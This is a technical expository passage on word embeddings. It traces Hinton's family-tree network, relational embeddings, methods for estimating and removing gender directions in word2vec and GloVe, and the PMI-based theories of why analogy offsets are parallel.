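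Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting values, and the network answered all four questions correctly in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are very little evidence, but they do show something beyond memorisation. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a program that relied on direct correlations between people would have avoided the correct answer. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the corresponding member of the other family, which suggests that it used the same features for both trees.

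The connections to the six person units confirmed this. One unit mainly separated English people from Italians, while most of the others ignored nationality. Another represented generation, with a middle level of activity for the middle generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. The training data included no labels for these properties.

### Why no unit represented a person's sex

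Hinton was surprised at first that none of the six person units represented sex, but he thought the choice of relations probably explained it. Each of the twelve terms already determines the sex of person 2, so the network doesn't need information about the sex of person 1. One of the six relation units served only to predict the sex of person 2.

An example shows that the information is unnecessary. Suppose Colin and Charlotte had identical sets of six numbers. They have the same parents, uncles and aunts, so questions about those relatives have the same answers for both. "Sister" could still lead to Charlotte and "brother" to Colin, because the data contain no question about Colin's brother or Charlotte's sister. The same works for Christopher and Penelope, with "wife" leading to Penelope and "husband" to Christopher.

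The network did have to distinguish Colin from his sister Charlotte at the output. The last six units before the output must have different activity for each of them, or the network couldn't activate one and not the other. So the same network had to separate brother from sister as possible answers, but not as the subject of a question. This supports the idea that training builds a feature when it is needed for prediction.

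This support is limited because Hinton inspected individual units, and a network can spread a feature over several of them. The absence of a unit for sex therefore doesn't prove that no direction separated men from women. Hinton also shrank every connection by 0.2% after each update to make the connections easier to interpret, so any difference that didn't reduce the error gradually shrank too. Without this step, some of the random initial differences between Colin and Charlotte could have survived even if they didn't reduce the error.

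Hinton suggested that adding a relation like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to represent the sex of person 1. If Christopher and Penelope had identical numbers, the network couldn't output the correct spouse for both. He didn't report training such a network. *Neural Structural Reasoner* adds a symmetric "sibling" relation to his data, along with five relations that combine several steps, to test whether a model can reuse simple relations in longer chains.

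Replications support Hinton's positive findings about the units better than they support his test scores. In cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a recent online version, nationality, generation and branch all appeared, but each was spread over two or three of the six units. Only six of ten runs learned all the training facts, and the ten runs averaged 1.9 correct answers on four held-out questions. Cybertronai calls this a faithful match to Hinton's result, which it gives as two out of four, but Hinton reported four correct in one run and three in the other. The replication also used a slightly different family tree, different units and a different measure of error, so its lower score doesn't show that Hinton's was a fluke. A smaller replication, jerryy33's *Learning by back-propagating*, found units for nationality and noisier ones for generation, though jerryy33 could not interpret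 some of the other connections. Neither replication reports checking whether any units encoded sex.

### Relations as matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, returned to the family trees with a simpler system that represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix. To find Colin's aunt, the program multiplies the vector for "Colin" by the matrix for "aunt" and finds the person whose vector is nearest the result.

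Training can't simply minimise the distance to the right answer, because setting every vector and matrix to zero would achieve that perfectly. Instead, the program treats the result of the multiplication as a blurred observation of one of the people. If the relation is R and the person is a, it gives each possible answer v a probability proportional to

exp(−|Ra − v|²),

where |Ra − v| is the distance between the result and v. It then adjusts all vectors and matrices to make the correct answers more probable, which moves the result towards them and away from everyone else.

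With three numbers per person, the system learned all 112 facts. It also answered correctly after training without 12 of them, even when the 12 included both facts about Colin's aunts. When a question has two answers, a single result can lie near both. In a solution trained on all the data, the result for Colin's aunt was 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, while the next closest person was 3.06 away.

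In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton gradually shifted the training goal towards making Ra equal to the correct vector. This improved generalisation, and after training without 28 of the 112 facts, the system could usually complete all of them. But they warn against requiring exact equality for relations with several correct answers, because Ra can equal several vectors only if those vectors become identical. In *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, they say the original method couldn't properly handle multiple correct answers and propose an extension that can.

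Paccanaro and Hinton also trained the system on a real family tree of 49 people. Almost all its mistakes came from counting every son or daughter of a person's parents as that person's brother or sister, which would make Colin his own brother. This rule follows naturally from multiplying matrices, since going up to the parent and down to the son leads back to Colin as well as to any brother he has. Paccanaro and Hinton point out that the data include no statement that people can't be their own siblings.

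An earlier experiment by Paccanaro and Hinton comes closer to Hinton's suggestion about "spouse". They replaced the twelve relations with six that ignore sex: spouse, child, parent, sibling, and the Italian words *zii* ("uncle or aunt") and *nipote* ("nephew or niece"). With two numbers per person, the system gave the same vector to both members of three pairs: Christopher and Penelope, Andrew and Christine, and Colin and Charlotte. Each of these people was therefore represented as their own spouse or sibling as well as the other person's. Partly because of this, the system made 14 errors on the 112 facts. With three numbers per person, it made none.

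Having to answer questions about spouses and siblings can therefore make a system separate people it would otherwise merge, if it has enough dimensions. But separating people isn't the same as representing their sex. Every fact in this data remains true if Christopher and Penelope swap places throughout, so the data can't show which of them is the man.

Suppose a matrix S exactly swaps the vectors a and b for the spouses in each couple. Then S(a − b) = b − a, so S reverses the difference between them. If the space has only one direction that S reverses, the differences for all couples must lie along it. The couples would then have parallel offsets, but some might run from husband to wife and others from wife to husband. Putting all the men on the same side requires data that consistently distinguish men from women. Hinton's proposed mixture of "spouse" with gendered relations would provide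 this. Ordinary text also provides it, because "uncle" and "king" both tend to appear near "he" and "his", while "aunt" and "queen" tend to appear near "she" and "her".

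## Finding one gender direction, and what removing it leaves behind

The offsets of gendered pairs are only roughly parallel, so researchers estimate the gender direction from many words rather than from a single pair. The estimate depends on the words and method they choose. One way to check it is to remove the direction from the vectors and test whether a program can still tell masculine words from feminine ones.

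### Three ways to estimate the direction

1. The average offset. Subtract each masculine word from its feminine partner and average the results. This equals the average feminine vector minus the average masculine vector, so the method also works with two lists of unpaired words.
2. The first principal component of the offsets. This is the direction g of length 1 that makes the sum of (o · g)² over all the offsets o as large as possible. Dividing that sum by the total squared length of the offsets gives the share of variance that g explains. Because of the squares, entering a pair in the wrong order makes no difference, whereas it would cancel part of an average.
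3. The normal of a linear classifier. A program searches for a vector n and a number b that make n · x + b positive for feminine words x and negative for masculine ones. The points that score zero form a flat boundary, and n is perpendicular to it.

(Standard software for principal components subtracts the average from the data first. With offsets, that would throw away the very direction they share.)

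Even when all offsets are identical, these methods can disagree. Here is another invented space:

| Masculine word | Feminine word | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man (0, 0) | woman (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| uncle (3, 3) | aunt (4, 3) | (1, 0) |
| king (6, 6) | queen (7, 6) | (1, 0) |

The average offset and the first principal component are both (1, 0). Projecting the words onto that direction gives 0, 3 and 6 for the masculine words and 1, 4 and 7 for the feminine ones, so no cut-off separates them. A linear classifier can separate them by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 0 for every masculine word and 1 for every feminine word. Its normal, (1, −1), is the right direction for telling masculine words from feminine ones, but it is at 45 degrees to the offset, which is the right direction for getting from "uncle" to "aunt".

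### Ten pairs and the occupations

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) estimated the gender direction from ten word pairs, using principal components. They used public 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, kept 26,377 common words and phrases, and scaled every vector to length 1. The ten pairs were two pairs of family words (mother/father and daughter/son), three of pronouns (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), four of general words (girl/boy, woman/man, female/male and gal/guy) and one of names (Mary/John).

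To check the pairs, they asked online workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotyped gender, such as "sewing" and "football". They then sorted each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Daughter/son sorted 93% of the definitional words correctly, level with herself/himself, and did best on the stereotyped words, at 91%. The offset between two family words therefore also separates words like "sewing" from words like "football". The lowest scores were 75%, for Mary/John on the definitional words and for female/male on the stereotyped ones.

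The ten offsets were not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons: each pair has its own associations, some words have other uses (people "man" a station and "grandfather" a regulation), and counts from a finite text are noisy. Even so, the first principal component explained most of the variance. With ten random directions in 300 dimensions, each component would explain roughly a tenth.

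They projected occupation words onto the offset between "he" and "she" alone. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest to the feminine side, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest to the masculine side. The projections had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. Their correlation with projections in GloVe vectors trained on web pages was higher, at 0.81, so the ordering is not specific to one training method or one collection of text.

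Most of these projections are small, though. Across 327 occupations, the cosine with the gender direction averaged 0.08 in absolute value, while random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05. Zero also doesn't reliably separate masculine words from feminine ones, since both "male" and "female" lie on the feminine side, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason.

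### How much the result depends on the pair

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, used the same vectors and the same ten pairs, but measured 320 occupations with each pair separately. Only about a quarter of the occupations came out on the same side, masculine or feminine, for all ten pairs. On one measure, "surgeon" was masculine with she/he and feminine with woman/man. Even with she/he alone, "surgeon" could come out masculine and "surgeons" feminine.

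The angles between the ten offsets explain much of this. Their average cosine was 0.5, far above the zero that Zhang and colleagues found for random words, but still an angle of 60 degrees. With two directions that far apart, a vector unrelated to gender would fall on the male side of one and the female side of the other one time in three. When Zhang and colleagues replaced man/woman with king/queen, 28% of the occupations changed sides.

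The same average also implies a strong first principal component. Ten offsets of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.5 share a direction that explains at least (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of their variance. So the offsets can have a dominant shared direction even if individual pairs often disagree. Averaging the offsets should estimate that direction much better than using a single one. If the parts the pairs don't share were independent, a single offset would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared direction, and the average of all ten would have a cosine of about 0.95.

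Single pairs were also poor at classifying individual words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the correct gender averaged 0.42 for animal words such as "lioness" and 0.17 for stereotyped traits such as "compassionate", although mother/father reached 0.45 on the traits. The words in the earlier test were probably easier, because they were the words workers suggested most often.

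### Stereotype and word frequency

A direction that all ten pairs share may still contain stereotype. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, investigated whether this comes from the text or from the training method. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and calculated each word's gender association twice. In the embedding, it was the word's projection onto a pair's offset. In the text, it was proportional to

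log [p(word | he) / p(word | she)],

where p(word | he) is the probability of finding the word near "he". If the vectors reproduced the statistics of the text exactly, the two figures would be equal. Averaging over the ten pairs gave these sizes, regardless of sign:

| Words | In the text | In the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 randomly chosen words (speed, calf) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words (nurse, architect) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
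| 164 words gendered by definition (queen, dad) | 0.231 | 0.522 |

The small drop for random words could easily be due to chance. Since most of the vocabulary resembles that group, word2vec leaves most words no more gendered than they are in the text. But it increased the gender association of stereotyped words by over three-quarters and more than doubled that of words gendered by definition. The feminine association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, although the stereotyped word "doctor" became less gendered. The sizes of these changes depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated, but an error in those would affect all three groups similarly.

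Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. The vectors for two words can end up close because the words appear side by side or, indirectly, because they appear near the same other words. They report that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because people mention what they find unusual. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female", because it reflects many contexts besides that phrase.

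Word frequency can also distort the measurement, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors in word2vec. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman", so it favours neither. If "man" has length 5 and "woman" length 4, scaling both to length 1 changes the dot products to 0.4 and 0.5. "Door" now looks feminine only because "woman" is the rarer word. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against scaling the vectors before removing gender from them, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had done.

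### Removing one direction

To remove a direction g of length 1 from a vector w, subtract the part of w that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w · g)g.

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from words they thought should be neutral. They left words such as "queen" gendered, and adjusted pairs like grandmother/grandfather so that every neutral word was equally far from both members. Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 top-ranked she/he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy hardly changed.

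If these words differed in gender only along that direction, removing it should leave no trace of gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this on the altered vectors. They took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine of the supposedly neutral words, judged by their original projections, and divided them into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original groups with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, and it classified the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. The classifier still reached 96.53% on GloVe vectors trained to concentrate gender in their last number, which users could then drop.

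The main reason is that removing one of 300 directions barely changes most distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest another reason. If a word vector w has no component along woman − man, then w · woman = w · man, so the word is equally associated with both. The same equality is guaranteed for "policewoman" and "policeman" only if their offset points in the same direction as woman − man.

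The information that survived may reflect topics associated with men and women rather than gender in the narrow sense. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words such as "mother" and "queen" from the clustering and classification tests. The most feminine of the remaining words included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most masculine included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic alone. This matters for fairness because software that screens job applications could use the same topics to favour men. But the surviving information doesn't show that the difference between "uncle" and "aunt" takes up many directions.

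### Many directions or one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed gender directions one after another using iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes each vector's component along the classifier's normal, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what is left. They applied it to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words from each end of the he–she direction and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the masculine words from the feminine ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

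Ten rounds brought it down to 54.4%. Removing the offsets of Bolukbasi's ten pairs instead left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

But the number of rounds needed depends heavily on which directions the method removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the earlier gender experiments but removed only one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as multiple rounds had, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

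Removing one direction can be enough to hide gender from linear classifiers. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average vector. This holds for the average of any convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards, such as the squared error).

The proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, spreading the scores around their average can never reduce the loss, so the classifier does no better than it would if every word sat at its group's average. If the groups' averages coincide, the classifier therefore can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can beat a constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

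In the invented space at the start of this section, the averages differ by (1, 0). Removing that direction makes "man" coincide with "woman" and "uncle" with "aunt". Iterative nullspace projection instead removes the classifier's normal, (1, −1). This leaves "man" at (0, 0) and "uncle" at (3, 3), but moves "woman" to (0.5, 0.5) and "aunt" to (3.5, 3.5). The averages still differ, so a new classifier can beat guessing, and the method needs a second round.

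Simply deleting the first number is wasteful, however, because it also says something about what kind of word each one is. *LEACE* gives a formula for the smallest change that equalises the averages. It rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction, removes one direction there, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups, this amounts to

r(x) = x − [n · (x − m) / (n · δ)] δ,

where m is the average of all the words and δ is the difference between the group averages. The vector n is the normal from linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that gives less weight to directions in which words vary a lot. The formula uses n to measure how gendered a word is, and moves the word along δ to compensate. In the example, "man" and "woman" both land at (0.5, 0), and "uncle" and "aunt" at (3.5, 3). No word moves by more than half a unit.

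The theorem applies to any division of words into two groups, even a random one, so this success is not evidence that gender is a single direction in any special sense. The direction to remove also depends on which words are in the groups. The difference between the two groups' averages, taken over thousands of words like "petite" and "rookie", need not resemble the offset from "man" to "woman", so removing ten hand-picked offsets can fail even when removing one calculated direction succeeds.

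### Grammatical gender in Spanish and French

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, *luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun in gender, so a gender direction learned from text can mix grammatical gender with the gender of people.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate the two in four language models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. They collected about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language and placed them both in fixed, neutral sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. From these they estimated the grammatical direction by three methods and removed it. A good estimate should close the gap between masculine and feminine nouns while preserving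 the gap between occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz*. These are the average results:

| Method | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Normal of a support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Normal from linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

A support vector machine is a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. Xiao and Li infer that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two populations than as a boundary. But the theorem in *LEACE* suggests a simpler explanation. Their score appears to measure the gap between the group averages. Removing the difference between the averages closes that gap almost by construction, while removing the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary usually doesn't.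 The ranking therefore shows which direction is best to remove, not which best describes grammatical gender.

Xiao and Li also say that the fixed sentences gave the purest direction. Using them removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, but the Wikipedia sentences had a better combined score in three of them. Spanish and French are also closely related, and the results may not carry over to languages with three genders or weaker agreement.

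### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of removing directions, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender labels with 85.0% accuracy, but a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. Whether a nonlinear classifier can recover gender therefore depends on the type of classifier. Gonen and Goldberg's own results can be explained without any nonlinear trace of gender, because they had removed only one direction. Even after ten hand-picked directions were removed from the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier was right 80.7% of the time.

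Embeddings can contain gender information that no linear method detects, for example when the gender offset depends on the kind of word. Suppose "uncle" is at (−1, 0), "aunt" at (1, 0), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (−1, 1), so the offset reverses between family and royal words. The masculine and feminine averages are both (0, 0.5), so the theorem applies. But a nonlinear classifier can use the second number to tell family words from royal ones, and then use the first to identify gender.

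Even a straight line can sort three of these four words correctly, because the theorem concerns average loss, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise points out that some linear scores can still help rank one word above another when the averages are equal. Among the family words alone, a line separates the genders perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same risk for biographies, where gender may be undetectable across all professions but detectable among nurses. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tackles nonlinear traces by training a neural network to detect the attribute and moving each vector towards the network's decision boundary.

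After removal, a word's neighbours also still indicate its original gender lean. Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned masculine or feminine. The correlation between this count and the occupation's original projection fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They caution that this need not reflect remaining gender bias, since "chemist" may still be close to other scientific words that used to lean masculine simply because they are about science.

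## How patterns of co-occurrence make offsets parallel

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other, so if the offsets of man/woman and uncle/aunt are parallel, the cause must lie in those co-occurrence patterns. The usual explanation is that replacing a masculine word with its feminine partner changes the frequencies of surrounding words in roughly the same proportions for every pair. For example, "she" becomes several times more common, "his" becomes rarer, and "the" stays about the same. Because training turns equal proportions into equal offsets, the offsets of these pairs end up roughly parallel.

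### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count says little about how closely two words are associated, because "the" appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce. For a word w and a context word c (a word within a few words of w), it is

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))],

where p(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares that contain each of them. A PMI of zero means that the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. If they co-occur twice as often, it is log 2, or 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). Dividing p(w, c) by p(w) gives p(c | w), the probability that a neighbour of w is c, so PMI also equals log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

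Suppose that "she" makes up 1% of all context words in some invented text:

| Word | Share of its neighbours that are "she" | PMI with "she" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 0.01 | log 1 = 0 |
| woman | 0.04 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| king | 0.005 | log 0.5 = −0.69 |
| queen | 0.02 | log 2 = 0.69 |

"Queen" is less strongly associated with "she" than "woman" is, because much of the writing about queens concerns other things. But the association with "she" increases by 1.39 both from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".

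### Why word2vec approximates PMI

The usual form of skip-gram, called skip-gram with negative sampling, contrasts each real pair (w, c) in the text with k fake pairs, which combine w with random context words. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c)),

where w is now the word's vector and c is the context word's separate vector. The loss for one real pair and its k fakes is

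−log σ(w · c) − [log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₖ)].

Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the loss is small when the program gives the real pair a high probability and the fake pairs low probabilities.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which dot products minimise this loss over a whole text. Suppose a particular pair turns up A times as a real pair and B times as a fake, and write x for its dot product. Its total contribution to the loss is

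−A log σ(x) − B log σ(−x).

With enough dimensions, training can set the dot product of each pair independently. The contribution is then smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when A σ(−x) = B σ(x). Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives x = log(A/B). In a text with N pairs, A is N p(w, c) and B is on average k N p(w) p(c), so

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Suppose a text has a million pairs, with "woman" as the word in 1,000 of them and "she" as the context word in 10,000. The two would co-occur 10 times by chance, but they actually co-occur 40 times, so their PMI is log(40/10), or 1.39. With five fake pairs for every real one, "woman" appears with "she" in 40 real pairs and about 50 fake ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 40/90, which corresponds to a dot product of log(40/50), or −0.22. This equals the PMI minus log 5 (1.39 − 1.61).

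The original word2vec algorithm draws context words for the fakes in proportion to their count raised to the power 3/4. This shifts every word's dot product with a given context word by the same amount. Like log k, the shift disappears when one word vector is subtracted from another. But *Analogies Explained* shows that log k remains as an additional error in sums such as "man" plus "royal".

### How GloVe differs

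GloVe works from the counts directly. If X is the number of times w and c co-occur, the method of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, minimises the sum over all pairs of

f(X) (w · c + b_w + b_c − log X)².

Training adjusts a bias b_w for each word and a bias b_c for each context word. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so more frequent pairs get more weight up to a limit, and pairs that never co-occur get none.

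Pennington and colleagues derived this formula by considering ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. The ratio is therefore far from 1 for words that distinguish "ice" from "steam", and close to 1 for words that don't. They chose the formula so that the difference between two word vectors would encode these ratios, which means linear offsets were partly built into GloVe. The loss in word2vec also produces a link to these ratios, although it wasn't designed to.

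The biases also give GloVe more freedom. If they match the logarithms of the words' overall counts, the dot products equal PMI. If they don't, the dot product of woman − man with every context vector contains an extra constant, which may differ from the constant for queen − king. *Analogies Explained* suggests that analogies in GloVe have the same cause as in word2vec, but that this freedom may weaken the effect.

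### From equal ratios to equal offsets

The ratio argument starts from the assumption that, for every context word c,

p(c | woman) / p(c | man) = p(c | queen) / p(c | king).

Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives examples of how this might work. Both ratios are around 1 for "sleep", "the" and "food", and further from 1 for words such as "she" and "dress".

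If the dot products equal PMI − log k, then

c · (woman − man) = PMI(woman, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [p(c | woman) / p(c | man)],

because p(c) and log k cancel. For "she" in the example, the result is log(0.04/0.01) = log 4 = 1.39. The same calculation for queen − king gives log(0.02/0.005), which is also log 4.

Let z be the difference between the two offsets, (queen − king) − (woman − man). If the ratios agree for every context word, then c · z = 0 for every context vector c. If the context vectors also span the space, every vector is a weighted sum of them, including z, so z · z = 0. Only the zero vector has zero length, so z is zero and the two offsets are identical.

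If all the context vectors lay in a flat sheet, z could be perpendicular to the sheet without affecting any dot product. The context vectors are unlikely to lie in such a sheet, because there are perhaps a hundred thousand of them and only a few hundred dimensions.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves that two word pairs have equal offsets if and only if their co-occurrence ratios agree for every word in the vocabulary. The proof assumes that the dot products equal PMI − log k exactly and that the context vectors span the space.

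### What happens when one ratio is wrong

Suppose "she" makes up only 1% of the neighbours of "queen" instead of 2%, because many of the queens in the text are bees or chess pieces. The ratio for queen/king then drops from 4 to 2, and the PMI difference from 1.39 to 0.69.

The effect on the offsets is easy to see in a space with two dimensions and two context words, "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (0, 1). Each coordinate of an offset is then the logarithm of one ratio. If "he" is a quarter as common near the feminine word in both pairs, the offsets are

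woman − man = (1.39, −1.39) and queen − king = (0.69, −1.39).

They are now 18 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.95. Adding the man-to-woman offset to "king" misses "queen" by 0.69.

The cosine also depends on which of the equally good solutions training reaches, and the text doesn't determine this. If we multiply the second number of every word vector by 3 and divide the second number of every context vector by 3, all the dot products between words and context words stay the same, and so does the word2vec loss, but the cosine between the two offsets rises to 0.99. Such a change may make roughly parallel offsets more or less parallel, but equal offsets stay equal.

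In real text, some of the ratios won't match. Phrases like "king and queen" make "king" a common context word near "queen", but nothing comparable makes it more common near "woman" relative to "man". Names are another likely exception. Lee lists "Henry" and "Elizabeth" among the contexts whose ratios differ from 1, but English history probably makes the ratio for "Henry" much higher between "king" and "queen" than between "man" and "woman". "Uncle" and "aunt" should have fewer exceptions, though "Uncle Sam" is one.

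### Four explanations from 2016 to 2019

The ratio argument doesn't explain why the ratios should match. As Korchinski and colleagues point out, it also leaves open how closely they must match and how many dimensions an embedding needs. Four fuller explanations come from Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016); Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*; Ethayarajh and colleagues; and *Analogies Explained*. Lee summarised the 2016 theory in a thesis that Arora supervised.

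| Explanation | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arora and colleagues | A slowly drifting topic generates the text, and word vectors are evenly spread in all directions | PMI is roughly proportional to the dot product of two word vectors, even in few dimensions |
| Gittens and colleagues | All words are equally common | The vector of a word is the sum of the vectors of words that jointly mean the same |
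| Ethayarajh and colleagues | The embedding reproduces the co-occurrence table exactly, and context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors | Equal offsets require equal co-occurrence scores on opposite sides of the parallelogram |
| *Analogies Explained* | The text is large enough to estimate how often small groups of words co-occur, and compression roughly preserves sums | Offsets are equal apart from explicit error terms |

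Arora and colleagues imagine a point that wanders slowly through the space while the text is being written. At each moment, words whose vectors point towards it are the most likely to appear. According to Lee, the logarithm of a word's frequency then grows with the squared length of its vector, and the logarithm of the frequency with which two words co-occur grows with |w + w′|². Subtracting the terms for the individual words leaves

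|w + w′|² − |w|² − |w′|² = 2 w · w′,

so PMI is proportional to the dot product of the two word vectors, up to a small error. This is the only one of the four theories that derives the low-dimensional vectors directly instead of starting from an exact table. Korchinski and colleagues note that it also limits the damage from ratios that don't quite match, but only because it assumes that the space is perfectly symmetric.

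Real embeddings don't have that symmetry. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the context vectors, and that this effect depends on the ratio of real to fake pairs in training.

The PMI table is also evidence against the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. A symmetric table can be split into independent patterns called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength. Evenly spread vectors in 300 dimensions would produce 300 patterns of equal strength, but Korchinski and colleagues show that the strengths in real text vary widely. The strongest patterns also have meanings related to the analogies, and there is no reason to expect this in a space without preferred directions. They propose describing words by attributes such as feminine and royal instead,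 which makes the ratios match by design.

Arora's theory also uses the same vector for a word and for its role as context, so a word's PMI with itself would have to be proportional to the squared length of its vector. Any word that appears near itself less often than chance would then need a negative squared length, which is impossible. *Analogies Explained* makes the point more generally: using one vector for both roles requires the PMI table to be positive semidefinite, and real PMI tables aren't.

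Gittens and colleagues start from sums. If "king" means the same as "man" and "royal" together, and "queen" the same as "woman" and "royal", then

king = man + royal and queen = woman + royal.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes "royal" and leaves queen − king = woman − man. The derivation's weak point is its assumption that all words are equally common. In real text, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that Gittens and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

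The assumption matters because, in skip-gram without negative sampling, the dot product w · c follows log p(c | w), which is higher for common context words. Adding the vectors for "man" and "royal" therefore counts how common c is twice. This has little effect on the offset, because the equations for "king" and "queen" contain the same excess, and subtraction removes it. A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes "royal" makes the same difference to both words, which is much of what the theory is supposed to explain.

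### A condition for exact analogies

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a test of exact analogies that uses only how often the words in question co-occur. Their score for two words is

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y),

which they call co-occurrence shifted PMI. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as this score rises. Four words can then form a parallelogram only if king/queen has the same score as man/woman, and king/man the same as queen/woman. In more than two dimensions, equal opposite sides aren't enough, an objection that *Analogies Explained* raised. A later version of the paper therefore also requires the four words to lie in one plane and spells out several other assumptions.

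These conditions are necessary for equal offsets but don't guarantee them, because two opposite sides may cross. For example, if "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (3, 1), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (4, 0), the opposite sides are equal in length, but the two gender offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

One of the added assumptions is that p(w | w), the probability of a word appearing near itself, is the same for every word. In Wikipedia, a word's frequency had a correlation of 0.825 with how often it appeared near itself, which is roughly consistent with this assumption. But the assumption also implies that rare words have longer vectors than frequent ones. Arora's theory predicts the reverse, which is also the usual pattern in word2vec. The two theories can't both describe the same vectors, although both imply that gender offsets should be parallel.

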